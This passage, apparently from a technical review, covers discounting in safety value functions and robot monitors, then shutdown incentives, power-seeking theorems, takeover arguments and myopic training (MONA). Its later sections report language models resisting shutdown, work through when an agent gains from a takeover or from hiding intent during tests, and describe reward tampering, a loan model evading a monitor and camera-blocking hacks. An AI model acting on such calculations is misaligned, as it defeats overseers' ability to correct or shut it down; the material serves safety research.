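Here γ acts as the probability that the process continues. With probability 1−γ it ends, and the current reading is final. Taking a maximum with ℓ(s) never widens the gap between two guesses, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the update is a contraction with one solution. For the parked robot, an initial guess of 5 is too high by 6, and after k updates the error is 6γᵏ. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) similarly reports that, for a related discounted update, the effect of an incorrect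 starting guess fades over a long enough horizon.

But discounting also changes the answer. Suppose a machine reads −1 for N steps and then certainly fails, after which the reading stays at +1. Let V_N be its value N steps before failure.

1. At the failure, V₀ = 1.
2. One step earlier, V₁ = −(1−γ) + γ = 2γ − 1.
3. In general, V_N = −(1−γ) + γV_{N−1}, so V_N + 1 = γ(V_{N−1} + 1).
4. Hence V_N = 2γᴺ − 1.

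For a machine that is certain to fail in N steps, the true safety value is +1 at every step, but the discounted value is negative once γᴺ falls below one half. A monitor that relies on the sign of the discounted value therefore classifies the machine as safe when failure is more than 6 steps away at γ = 0.9, or more than 68 at γ = 0.99. This limit is the half-life from the first section. The robot whose cracked axle breaks after 500 rounds has a discounted value of −0.987 at γ = 0.99, almost the same as a sound robot's.

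The half-life applies only because the safe and unsafe readings are equally large. If the readings are −a before the failure and +b after it, the value is −a + (a+b)γᴺ, which turns negative when γᴺ falls below a/(a+b). With a = 10 and b = 1, a γ of 0.99 gives the right sign only when the failure is at most 9 steps away. Large early safety margins can therefore outweigh a later failure.

The van shows the same effect with realistic readings. It brakes from 20 metres away and hits the pedestrian 20 steps later. If the reading stays at +2 after the impact, the discounted value at the start is +0.33 at γ = 0.99 but −1.17 at γ = 0.98. The negative value wrongly marks the van as safe, even though the impact comes within the 34-step half-life at γ = 0.98.

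When outcomes are certain, the exact discounted value never exceeds the true one, because each update mixes the worst reading from the present onward with the present reading, which can't be higher. A planner that relies on the discounted value may therefore miss a danger, but it won't flag a safe trajectory as dangerous.

### Raising γ or fixing an end date

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value, so engineers often start training with a low γ and raise it gradually. But a high γ still slows learning and lets errors build up. In the example with readings of −1 and +1, γ must exceed 0.9993 to give the right sign 1,000 steps before failure. Cutting an initial error to a hundredth of its size can then take about 6,640 updates, compared with 459 at γ = 0.99. An error of 0.001 in each update can build up to about 1.4, enough to change the sign of a value that should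 be +1 or −1.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes a similar problem in related tasks where an agent must reach a target without failing on the way. When the agent learns from graded distance readings, stable training requires a warm start on an ordinary reward, followed by a gradual increase in the discount factor.

A moderate γ is less of a problem when danger develops quickly. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, applied a discounted safety equation to cars swerving around sudden obstacles on slippery roads. Their safety measure combines the distance to the obstacle with the car's stability, since a swerve that avoids the obstacle can still end in a skid. They used the learned value as a cost in a constrained MDP. In simulations and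 with a real vehicle, the controller reached its goal more often than the alternatives and kept larger safety margins.

A designer who asks only about the next K steps can do without discounting. The value at step K is the reading at that step, and the learner works backwards from it. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, divide the K steps into windows and train them from last to first. They correct each window's values against simulated runs, giving extra weight to states that the network marks as safe but from which the run fails. They then freeze the window and use it as the fixed end point for the one before it. They tested the method on problems with up to 80 dimensions and on a small physical racing car. The drawback of looking only K steps ahead is that a failure at step K + 1 has no effect on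 the value.

### Discounting the reading itself

Another approach is to multiply each reading by γᵗ before taking the maximum:

V(s₀) = max over t of γᵗℓ(s_t), which satisfies V(s) = max{ℓ(s), γV(s′)}.

Discounting doesn't change the sign of a reading, because γᵗ is positive. If any future reading is positive, the value is too. In the example with readings of −1 and +1, the value N steps before failure is γᴺ, which is positive for every N. This update is also a contraction.

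Choi and colleagues earlier defined a discounted safety value that preserves signs in this way. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, proved that a Bellman-type update has this kind of value as its only solution, which makes it suitable for learning. They contrast it with the 2018 minimum-discounted-reward method, which also gives a contraction but only approximates the set of states from which a system can reach a target.

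Discounting preserves whether the value is positive, but over an infinite horizon it removes the safety margin. The parked robot's discounted readings are −1, −γ, −γ² and so on, which rise towards zero, so its value is 0. Every other state that stays safe forever also has a value of 0, as long as readings are bounded, so a van that stops a few centimetres outside the limit gets the same value as one that stops ten metres away. Over a finite horizon of T steps, the parked robot's value is −γᵀ, so some margin remains.

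El-Hajj and colleagues work mainly with the problem of reaching a target, where a negative reading means that the system is inside it. They describe a state as able to reach the target if its value is zero or less. This test fails over an infinite horizon, because a state that can never reach the target also has a value of zero. Only strictly negative values identify the states that can. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adds up a running cost instead of taking the best or worst reading, uses the strict test.

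In practice, a learner also has to tell very small numbers apart. At γ = 0.99, the robot with the cracked axle has a value of 0.0066 and a sound robot has a value of 0, so a network with errors of 0.01 can't distinguish them.

Discounting the readings can also distort the choice between two harmful courses. Suppose an agent must accept either a bump with a reading of 1 now or a crash with a reading of 10 in 300 steps. At γ = 0.99, the crash counts as 0.49, so an agent that minimises the value chooses the crash. The sign of the value shows that both courses are unsafe, but not which is worse.

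A designer can also preserve the sign in Fisac and colleagues' equation by replacing every safe reading with 0, with the same loss of margin. Ganai and colleagues note that the two discounted equations become identical if the reading is 0 in safe states and 1 in failed ones. Both then give the discounted failure probability from the previous section.

A reading of 0 or 1 is also easier to interpret when outcomes are random. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing, which gives a reading of +1, and otherwise stays at −1. Its average worst reading is −0.98, which looks safe even though the machine can fail. With readings of 0 and 1, the undiscounted average is 0.01, which is the probability of failure.

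### Separating stability from accuracy

In Fisac and colleagues' equation, γ has two jobs that conflict. It must be below 1 for learning to be stable and close to 1 for the answer to be right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, give each job its own parameter. Their learner looks at a stretch of a recorded trajectory instead of a single step:

1. It draws a random number of steps n, which equals k with probability (1−λ)λᵏ⁻¹ and averages 1/(1−λ).
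2. It takes the worst of the n readings ℓ(s₀) to ℓ(s_{n−1}).
3. With probability δⁿ, it also includes its current estimate V(s_n) in the maximum. Otherwise it ignores what comes after the stretch.
4. It moves V(s₀) towards the result.

With λ = 0, the stretch is always one step long, and the average update is the discounted safety Bellman equation with γ = δ. As λ approaches 1, the update uses more of the trajectory, and the learned value approaches the true safety value even if δ stays fixed. The average update shrinks the gap between two value estimates to at most E[δⁿ] = (1−λ)δ/(1−λδ) of its previous size, where n is the length of the stretch. This fraction falls as λ rises, so greater accuracy no longer weakens the contraction.

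The example with readings of −1 and +1 shows how much this helps. If λ = δ, the value N steps before failure is 2δᴺ(1 + N(1−δ)) − 1.

| Update | Longest delay with the right sign | Largest share of a gap left after one update |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, γ = 0.99 | 68 steps | 99% |
| One-step, γ = 0.999 | 692 steps | 99.9% |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.99 | 166 steps | 50% |
| λ = 0.999, δ = 0.99 | 797 steps | 9% |

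The sign is still wrong for failures that come late enough. Each update also needs a longer recording, averaging 1,000 steps in the last row. Real recordings end, so Chen and colleagues cap the random length. They acknowledge that this biases the result but have not worked out by how much.

### Tests on humanoid robots

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They trained walking policies, then learned a safety value for each. The robot had three tasks in simulation: balancing on flat ground, balancing on slopes and stairs, and avoiding moving obstacles while walking. A random disturbance at the start of each run pushed the robot towards danger.

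Chen and colleagues compared λ-reachability, with λ and δ both at 0.99, against a one-step method and a supervised method. The one-step method used Fisac and colleagues' equation and raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. The supervised method learned directly from the worst reading in the rest of each recorded run. They treat the supervised method as an ideal to aim for, because such complete labels are rarely available outside controlled tests.

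Each cell below contains two numbers. The first is the warning time as a share of the time from the start of a run to the first violation, so 100% means that the warning came at the start. The second is the share of missed dangers, meaning states that led to a violation but had a safe value.

| Test | λ-reachability | One-step | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% / 0.2% | 22% / 49% | 99.99% / 0.1% |
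| Simulation, rough ground | 98% / 6% | 22% / 60% | 99% / 3% |
| Simulation, obstacles | 99% / 6% | 23% / 60% | 99.7% / 2% |
| Real robot, pushed | 81% / 20% | 62% / 45% | 84% / 20% |
| Real robot, balls thrown at it | 74% / 31% | 14% / 72% | 80% / 23% |

In simulation, λ-reachability came close to the supervised ideal, while the one-step method missed about half or more of the dangers. With λ lowered to 0.5, which gives an average stretch of two steps, λ-reachability missed 32% of dangers on flat ground and 48% with obstacles. Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the share of dangers missed on flat ground from 0.2% to 8%.

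The average squared error in the value was also much lower for λ-reachability than for the one-step method on flat ground (0.09 versus 1.04) and on rough ground (0.08 versus 0.40). In the obstacle task the errors were closer (0.13 versus 0.18), although the one-step method missed about ten times as many dangers. A designer who checks only the average error could therefore accept a poor monitor in a task like that one.

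Chen and colleagues attribute the one-step method's failure mainly to slow learning, since each update passes information about a violation back by only one step. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap would remain after longer training. It also provides little evidence about harm that occurs long after a disturbance. Limiting the stretches to 50 steps instead of 200 barely changed the results, which suggests that most violations happened soon after the disturbance.

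The results are less reassuring on the real robot, where even the best method in each test missed about a fifth of the dangers. When the researchers pushed the robot, λ = 0.5 did slightly better than 0.99, with a warning time of 84% and 19% of dangers missed. They suggest that noisy sensors make long predictions unreliable, whereas the path of a thrown ball, tracked by motion capture, is easier to predict. They recommend choosing λ so that the average stretch, 1/(1−λ), matches the usual time to failure.

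### Counting safe arrivals instead of failures

A claim that a machine will never fail covers infinitely many steps. Yun and colleagues replace it with the claim that the machine will reach the base set in a finite number of steps without failing on the way. The base set is a small set of states where a controller is proven to keep the machine safe forever. For a drone, it could be a set of states close to steady hovering.

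The safe-arrival value is β^N if the machine reaches the base set after N steps without failing first, and 0 otherwise. Here β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value satisfies

V(s) = 1 in the base set, 0 in a failed state, and βV(s′) everywhere else.

This update is a contraction for every β below 1. If outcomes are certain, the value is positive exactly when the machine arrives safely, so a positive value means the state is recoverable, and β affects only the value's size.

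Suppose the van's base set contains the states in which it is standing still at least two metres from the pedestrian. From 30 metres away, the van reaches this set in 30 steps, so the value is 0.74 at β = 0.99 and 0.04 at β = 0.9. From 20 metres away, the van hits the pedestrian before reaching the set, so the value is 0 in both cases.

Discounting is much less dangerous here because it reduces the weight of late recoveries instead of late failures. If a learner rounds a small value down to zero, it rejects a safe state rather than accepting a doomed one. The method also rejects states from which the machine could stay safe forever without entering the base set. When outcomes are random, a positive value means only that the machine could reach the base set safely, so a test that checks only the sign would accept a state with a 1% chance of recovery.

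### What a learned value does not certify

All these exact results apply to the solution of an equation, but a trained network only approximates that solution. Engineers train and test the network on a sample of states, and its output can have the wrong sign between the sampled states. A value learned for one policy also gives no information about what happens after a switch to another policy.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between theory and practice. It combines reward and safety in one value function and still uses Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation for the safety part. In theory, the final policy is safe at all times, but the analysis covers finite sets of states and identifies the safe set only as γ approaches 1. In tests on simulated control tasks, the method had nearly zero violations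 when used with neural networks.

Yun and colleagues use the learned value only to train a backup policy that steers the machine to the base set. For safety, they rely on a separate check during operation, which simulates the backup policy from the current state and restricts the next action so that a safe return remains possible within a fixed time. If the task policy's action is forbidden, the system substitutes the closest permitted one. A poor backup policy restricts the machine more but does not invalidate the check.

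In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
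| Check with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Check with a learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |

With a learned backup policy, the quadrotor could recover from 84% of relevant states, up from 60%, which let it fly closer to the ceiling. When Yun and colleagues removed the check after training, every episode had at least one violation, because the task policy had learned to depend on the check.

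The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model, a proven base set, and a starting state from which the backup policy can return in time. The check can miss hazards that its model omits. If the delivery robot's model leaves out axle wear, every simulated return to the depot succeeds, and the check permits the shortcut that cracks the axle.

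## Checking what a patient agent gains from power and from staying switched on

Backup controllers and safety checks work only if the agent cannot disable them. The simplest such safeguard is an off switch. An agent that earns reward only while it is running may earn more if nobody can use the switch, and how much more depends heavily on γ.

### What it is worth to prevent a shutdown

Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step while it is running and 0 after a shutdown. An operator will shut it down at the next step unless the agent pays k now to prevent this. Preventing the shutdown is worth

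γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ),

so the agent pays whenever k is less than this. If the shutdown is n steps away, the sum starts at γⁿ and comes to γⁿ/(1−γ).

| γ | Shutdown at the next step | Shutdown in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 905 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent would give up nine steps' worth of reward to stop a shutdown one step away, but almost nothing to stop one 100 steps away. This difference helps the operator only if the agent has to act early. If the agent can block the shutdown at the last moment, it waits until the shutdown is one step away and would then give up the same amount to prevent it.

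An operator might instead have a fixed chance p of shutting the agent down at each step. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares an agent that accepts this risk with one that gives up a step's reward and pays a cost C to remove the risk for good. Removing it is worthwhile if

C < γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 in reward to remove the risk. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, it would give up as much as 3.74. With γ = 0.9 and p = 1%, it would leave the risk in place even if C were zero, because the reward lost in the step it takes to remove the risk exceeds the expected loss from the risk itself. When C is zero, the agent removes the risk only if γ exceeds 1/(1+√p), which is 0.909 for a 1% risk and 0.990 for a risk of one in 10,000.

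Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If a failed attempt means immediate shutdown, the agent with γ = 0.99 and p = 1% needs a 51% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile, even if it carries no other penalty.

Negative rewards reverse the incentive to stay on. An agent that loses 1 on every step while running, and nothing after a shutdown, would accept an immediate penalty of up to 99 at γ = 0.99 to be shut down at the next step. Designers often penalize a robot for each step to make it hurry, so they can create this incentive by accident. It is also unsafe, since the robot might do something alarming to make the operator shut it down.

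When rewards change sign over time, γ can determine whether an agent has an incentive to be shut down or to keep running. Suppose that running gives the agent a reward of −1 on each of the next ten steps and +1 on every step after that. Preventing a shutdown at the next step is then worth γ(2γ¹⁰ − 1)/(1−γ), which is −2.7 at γ = 0.9 and +80 at γ = 0.99. The agent has an incentive to be shut down if γ is below 0.933 and to keep running if γ is above it.

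Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a more general result that does not depend on this reward function. Under certain conditions on agents' preferences, more patient agents will give up more to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, which Thornley summarizes as "patience trades off against shutdownability".

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that people usually ask an agent to shut down because they think something is going wrong. The request is therefore evidence of possible harm, so an agent that cares about that harm should become less willing to continue.

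Whether an agent accepts a shutdown request also depends on γ. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 earns 1 per step but loses 10,000 if it causes a disaster, and it infers from a shutdown request that there is a 2% chance it will cause one if it keeps running. If the disaster would come at the next step, the expected discounted loss is 198, twice the 99 the agent would gain by running, so it accepts the shutdown. If the disaster would come 500 steps later, the expected loss is only 1.3, so the agent resists. Raising γ to 0.999 increases that loss to 121, but it also increases the gain from running to 999, so the agent still resists.

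### Measuring power

Each of these calculations starts from a known reward function. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what an optimal agent tends to do when its reward function is unknown. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so power does not grow just because a high γ makes every total larger.

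Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph that has a shutdown state and two rooms. Each room contains two states, and the agent can move back and forth between them. In the right room it can also stay in either state, but in the left room it can stay in only one. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, power is as follows (for the left room, measured from the state where the agent can stay):

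| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Right room | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A short-sighted agent has equal power in both rooms, because each room offers two choices for the next step. A patient agent has less power in the left room. If the better reward is in the state where the agent cannot stay, it can collect that reward only every other step.

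Gridworld experiments show the same shift from nearby options to distant ones. At γ = 0.01, power in a maze was about the same at every junction, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. At γ = 0.99, it was highest in a few cells near the centre, from which the agent could reach every other cell fairly quickly.

Heat maps of such results can exaggerate differences in power if they rescale the colours for each γ. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their power differs by at most 1−γ for rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by no more than 0.01. In an open grid of three cells by three, power near γ = 0 is 0.75 in a corner and 0.83 in the centre, but near γ = 1 it is 0.9 everywhere, because a few steps of travel barely reduce a very patient agent's return.

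### What the theorems prove

The main proofs rely on symmetry. Everything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, which also offers more options. If a reward function makes the left room better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the right room better. Each reward function that favours the left room is therefore paired with one that favours the right, so at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour the right room as favour the left.

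This result holds for every γ, but it requires the options to match step for step. At γ = 1, where Turner and colleagues rank policies by average reward, we only need to compare the places where the agent can end up. They prove that, for any given state, under most arrangements of the rewards an optimal agent does not end up there forever. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so under most arrangements an optimal agent avoids it.

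A different graph shows how much this depends on γ. From the start, the agent can shut down or enter a corridor of m states that leads to n rooms. It can't stop in the corridor, but it can stay in any room forever. If rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions that favour the corridor is

½ + γᵐ · (n/(n+1) − ½).

| γ | 1 corridor state, 2 rooms | 100 corridor states, 2 rooms | 100 corridor states, 999 rooms |
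|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 66.5% | 56% | 68% |
| 0.999 | 66.7% | 65% | 95% |
| near 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 99.9% |

With a long corridor, an agent at γ = 0.9 is about equally likely to prefer shutdown or the rooms, no matter how many rooms there are. The same reward function can also favour different branches at different values of γ. In the smallest version, which has one corridor state and two rooms, suppose shutdown earns 0.6 per step, the corridor earns 0, and the rooms earn 1 and 0.3. The agent shuts down if γ is below 0.6 and heads for the better room if γ is above it.

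The result for average reward does not always extend to discounted agents, even very patient ones. Suppose that, in the graph with 100 corridor states, one state earns 0 and every other state earns 1. If that state is in the corridor, shutting down is better at every γ below 1. If it is the shutdown state, the corridor is better, and if it is anywhere else, the two are equally good. Shutting down is therefore better in 100 arrangements and worse in only one. Average reward does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on the rewards in the corridor.

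Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

They also show that the optimal action is not always the one that gains more power. In one of their examples, going north leads to more power than going northeast (0.75 against 0.67) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Extra options improve how well an agent can do on average across many goals, but pursuing them may be a detour for most individual goals.

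The theorem guarantees only that the branch with more options is at least as good as the other under at least half of the arrangements. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure to three quarters for a toy example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), again using average reward. They showed that more symmetries strengthen the tendency, and suggested that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

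### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such theorems do not support the conclusion that AI is likely to disempower humanity. One objection is that an agent maximises the reward function it has, and counting the rearrangements of that function that would change its behaviour does not show how likely it was to acquire one of them. Training and design make some reward functions much more likely than others.

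Thorstad also points out that a designer could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If Dreamland had 999,000 states, compared with the 999 rooms, about 99.9% of very patient agents would choose it under the same random rewards.

If that result is believable, the shutdown problem has an easy solution. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would value all the harmless states about equally, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. This seems to be Thorstad's most damaging objection. The count depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states, and on the assumption that each state's reward can vary independently.

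Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This claim about the difficulty of design is plausible, but the symmetry argument doesn't establish it.

Another dispute is whether results about optimal policies apply to learned ones. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal, but note that the field aims to bring them closer to optimal. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

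In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took a different approach, which Thorstad discusses in the shutdown paper. They consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to states it never visited in training. Training does not determine the rewards of those states.

1. Take any reward function that fits the training and makes shutdown optimal.
2. Swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to.
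3. The new reward function fits the training equally well, and if γ is high enough, it makes shutdown suboptimal.

With more such states, more swaps are possible, and a smaller share of reward functions favours shutdown. γ must be high because the agent may have to accept low rewards on the way to the state it wants. To turn these counts into probabilities, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the reward functions that fit.

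Thorstad rejects that assumption because modern systems generalise from experience. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. This is a good reason to doubt the equal probabilities, but it doesn't show that an agent will generalise as its designer wants. An agent that learned in training to finish its task whatever the consequences could do the same in new situations.

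Experiments on language models provide some evidence on whether AI systems resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later found that explaining to three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance.

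Thorstad notes that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the models gave little cause for concern. The task also provides little evidence about patience, because finishing a few maths problems requires only a short horizon, and even at γ = 0.9 preventing an imminent shutdown is worth nine steps of reward.

### From keeping options to catastrophe

Even if trained agents tend to keep their options open, they will not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want that to help people. Money is useful for most human goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe requires an agent that values power so much, and human interests so little, that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity.

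Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking by one agent disempowers others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is right that the theorems don't give a probability of catastrophe. But a designer who knows the reward function doesn't need a theorem about most reward functions. They can do the shutdown calculation directly for that function, with the intended γ and with higher ones, to find how much reward the agent would give up to stay on. This assumes that the trained agent pursues the reward its designer wrote down, which Thorstad warns against taking for granted.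 An agent trained on a reward may end up pursuing something else.

### The case against building long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that the danger comes from long-term planning itself, and that a sufficiently capable long-term planner has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not its designers trained it by reinforcement learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how this could happen with an agent that seeks reward. The agent normally receives a high reward only when it satisfies a request, but it could receive the maximum at every step if it took control of its reward mechanism. To keep receiving it, the agent would have to stop people from turning it off or taking the mechanism back.

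A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose an agent earns r per step for honest work and would earn 1 per step after a takeover. The attempt costs c now and takes effect in n steps. It succeeds with probability q and otherwise leads to permanent shutdown. The agent gains from trying if

(q − r) · γⁿ/(1−γ) > c.

With r = 0.8, q = 0.95 and n = 100, the left-hand side is 0.00004 at γ = 0.9, 5.5 at γ = 0.99 and 136 at γ = 0.999. Patience can therefore make an attempt worthwhile even if it requires a large sacrifice. But if q is below r, the attempt isn't worthwhile at any γ, because the agent expects to lose more than it gains. An agent that already earns 99% of the maximum would need to be more than 99% sure of success.

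Cohen and colleagues also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. If misbehaviour in a test leads to shutdown, a patient agent that recognises the test gains a lot by behaving well. A high γ therefore makes a takeover more attractive and also gives the agent more reason to hide its intention. For this reason, they propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

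The argument assumes that escaping human control would help the agent achieve its goal, that no other goal outweighs this benefit, and that the agent is capable enough to have a realistic chance of escaping. Thorstad's objections apply mainly to the first two assumptions. The claim about testing makes the dispute hard to settle by experiment, since both sides would predict good behaviour in a test. This difficulty is a reason for caution with very capable agents, but it isn't evidence that any particular agent has a goal that escape would serve.

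The argument also assumes that developers will build agents that plan far ahead. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives two reasons to expect this. People have long-term objectives and will want help with them, and training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce agents that care about more than the immediate future. But Carlsmith adds that a short horizon may be easier to produce and check for than many other properties of an agent's objectives.

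## Shortening the horizon on purpose

An agent with γ = 0 will not give up any immediate reward to prevent its own shutdown. Some AI safety researchers want to deliberately build myopic agents for this reason. Hiding a goal, gathering influence and tampering with a reward signal all require giving up reward now for more reward later. An agent that gains nothing from later steps has no reason to make that trade, even if it knows exactly how the scheme would work.

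*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the proposal with a button that gives the agent +1 in the current training episode and −10 in the next. A patient agent does not press the button. Supporters of myopia want an agent that reliably presses it, even though pressing is worse overall, because an agent that refrains is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive agent does.

### Three ways to limit foresight

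Suppose the delivery robot's reward comes from a parcel counter. The robot can spend one round tampering with the counter, which costs it one parcel, and in every later round the counter then shows m parcels too many. Tampering pays if

mγ/(1−γ) > 1, or equivalently γ > 1/(1+m).

The threshold is γ = 0.5 with one false parcel per round and γ = 0.01 with 99. A lower γ makes the scheme less attractive, but a large enough later reward still justifies it unless γ = 0.

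With a hard cut-off, the agent gives substantial weight to the next few rewards and none to anything after them. A scheme that brings rewards only after the cut-off is worthless to the agent, however large those rewards are. But the false parcels start in the next round, so a robot that counts this round and the next equally will tamper if m exceeds 1.

Moving the cut-off can also have erratic effects. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two paths in which an agent that counts only the present reward earns 91 in total, while one that counts the first two rewards earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other.

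Both methods remove useful foresight along with the harmful kind. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, supplies foresight through the reward instead. The agent optimises a single step, but an overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful each action will be later. In each state s, the agent picks the action a that maximises

r(s,a) + A(s,a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions.

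If an engineer knows that a shortcut cracks the robot's axle, an approval of −300 keeps the robot from taking it, even though the robot considers only the current round. The engineer can also prevent the counter scheme without understanding it. A robot that spends a round tampering with its counter looks odd and delivers nothing, so the engineer has no reason to approve, and the robot gives up a delivery and gains nothing.

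MONA can in principle perform as well as full planning. If the approval A equals the expected value of the next state under the best policy, the agent's choice satisfies the Bellman equation and is optimal. If A is instead the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because in each state it picks the best action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it receives for the present action, so it may try to fool the overseer within a single step.

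### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same step-by-step rewards in the two environments that used language models.

In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that earns reward for passing them. Another model grades the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention coverage. Ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the test-writing step, so the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its code passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Over ten training runs per method, the MONA models scored lower than the ordinarily trained models on their own tests and higher on the separate ones.

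In the second experiment, a model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the right answer every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that beat the best score possible without nationality, while its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. In one example, it described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The same change had no effect on the MONA model, which scored close to the best possible without nationality.

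The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. With perfect approval, one-step agents did the task as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a horizon at which it performed strongly without hacking.

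Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures for neural-network agents in this environment:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

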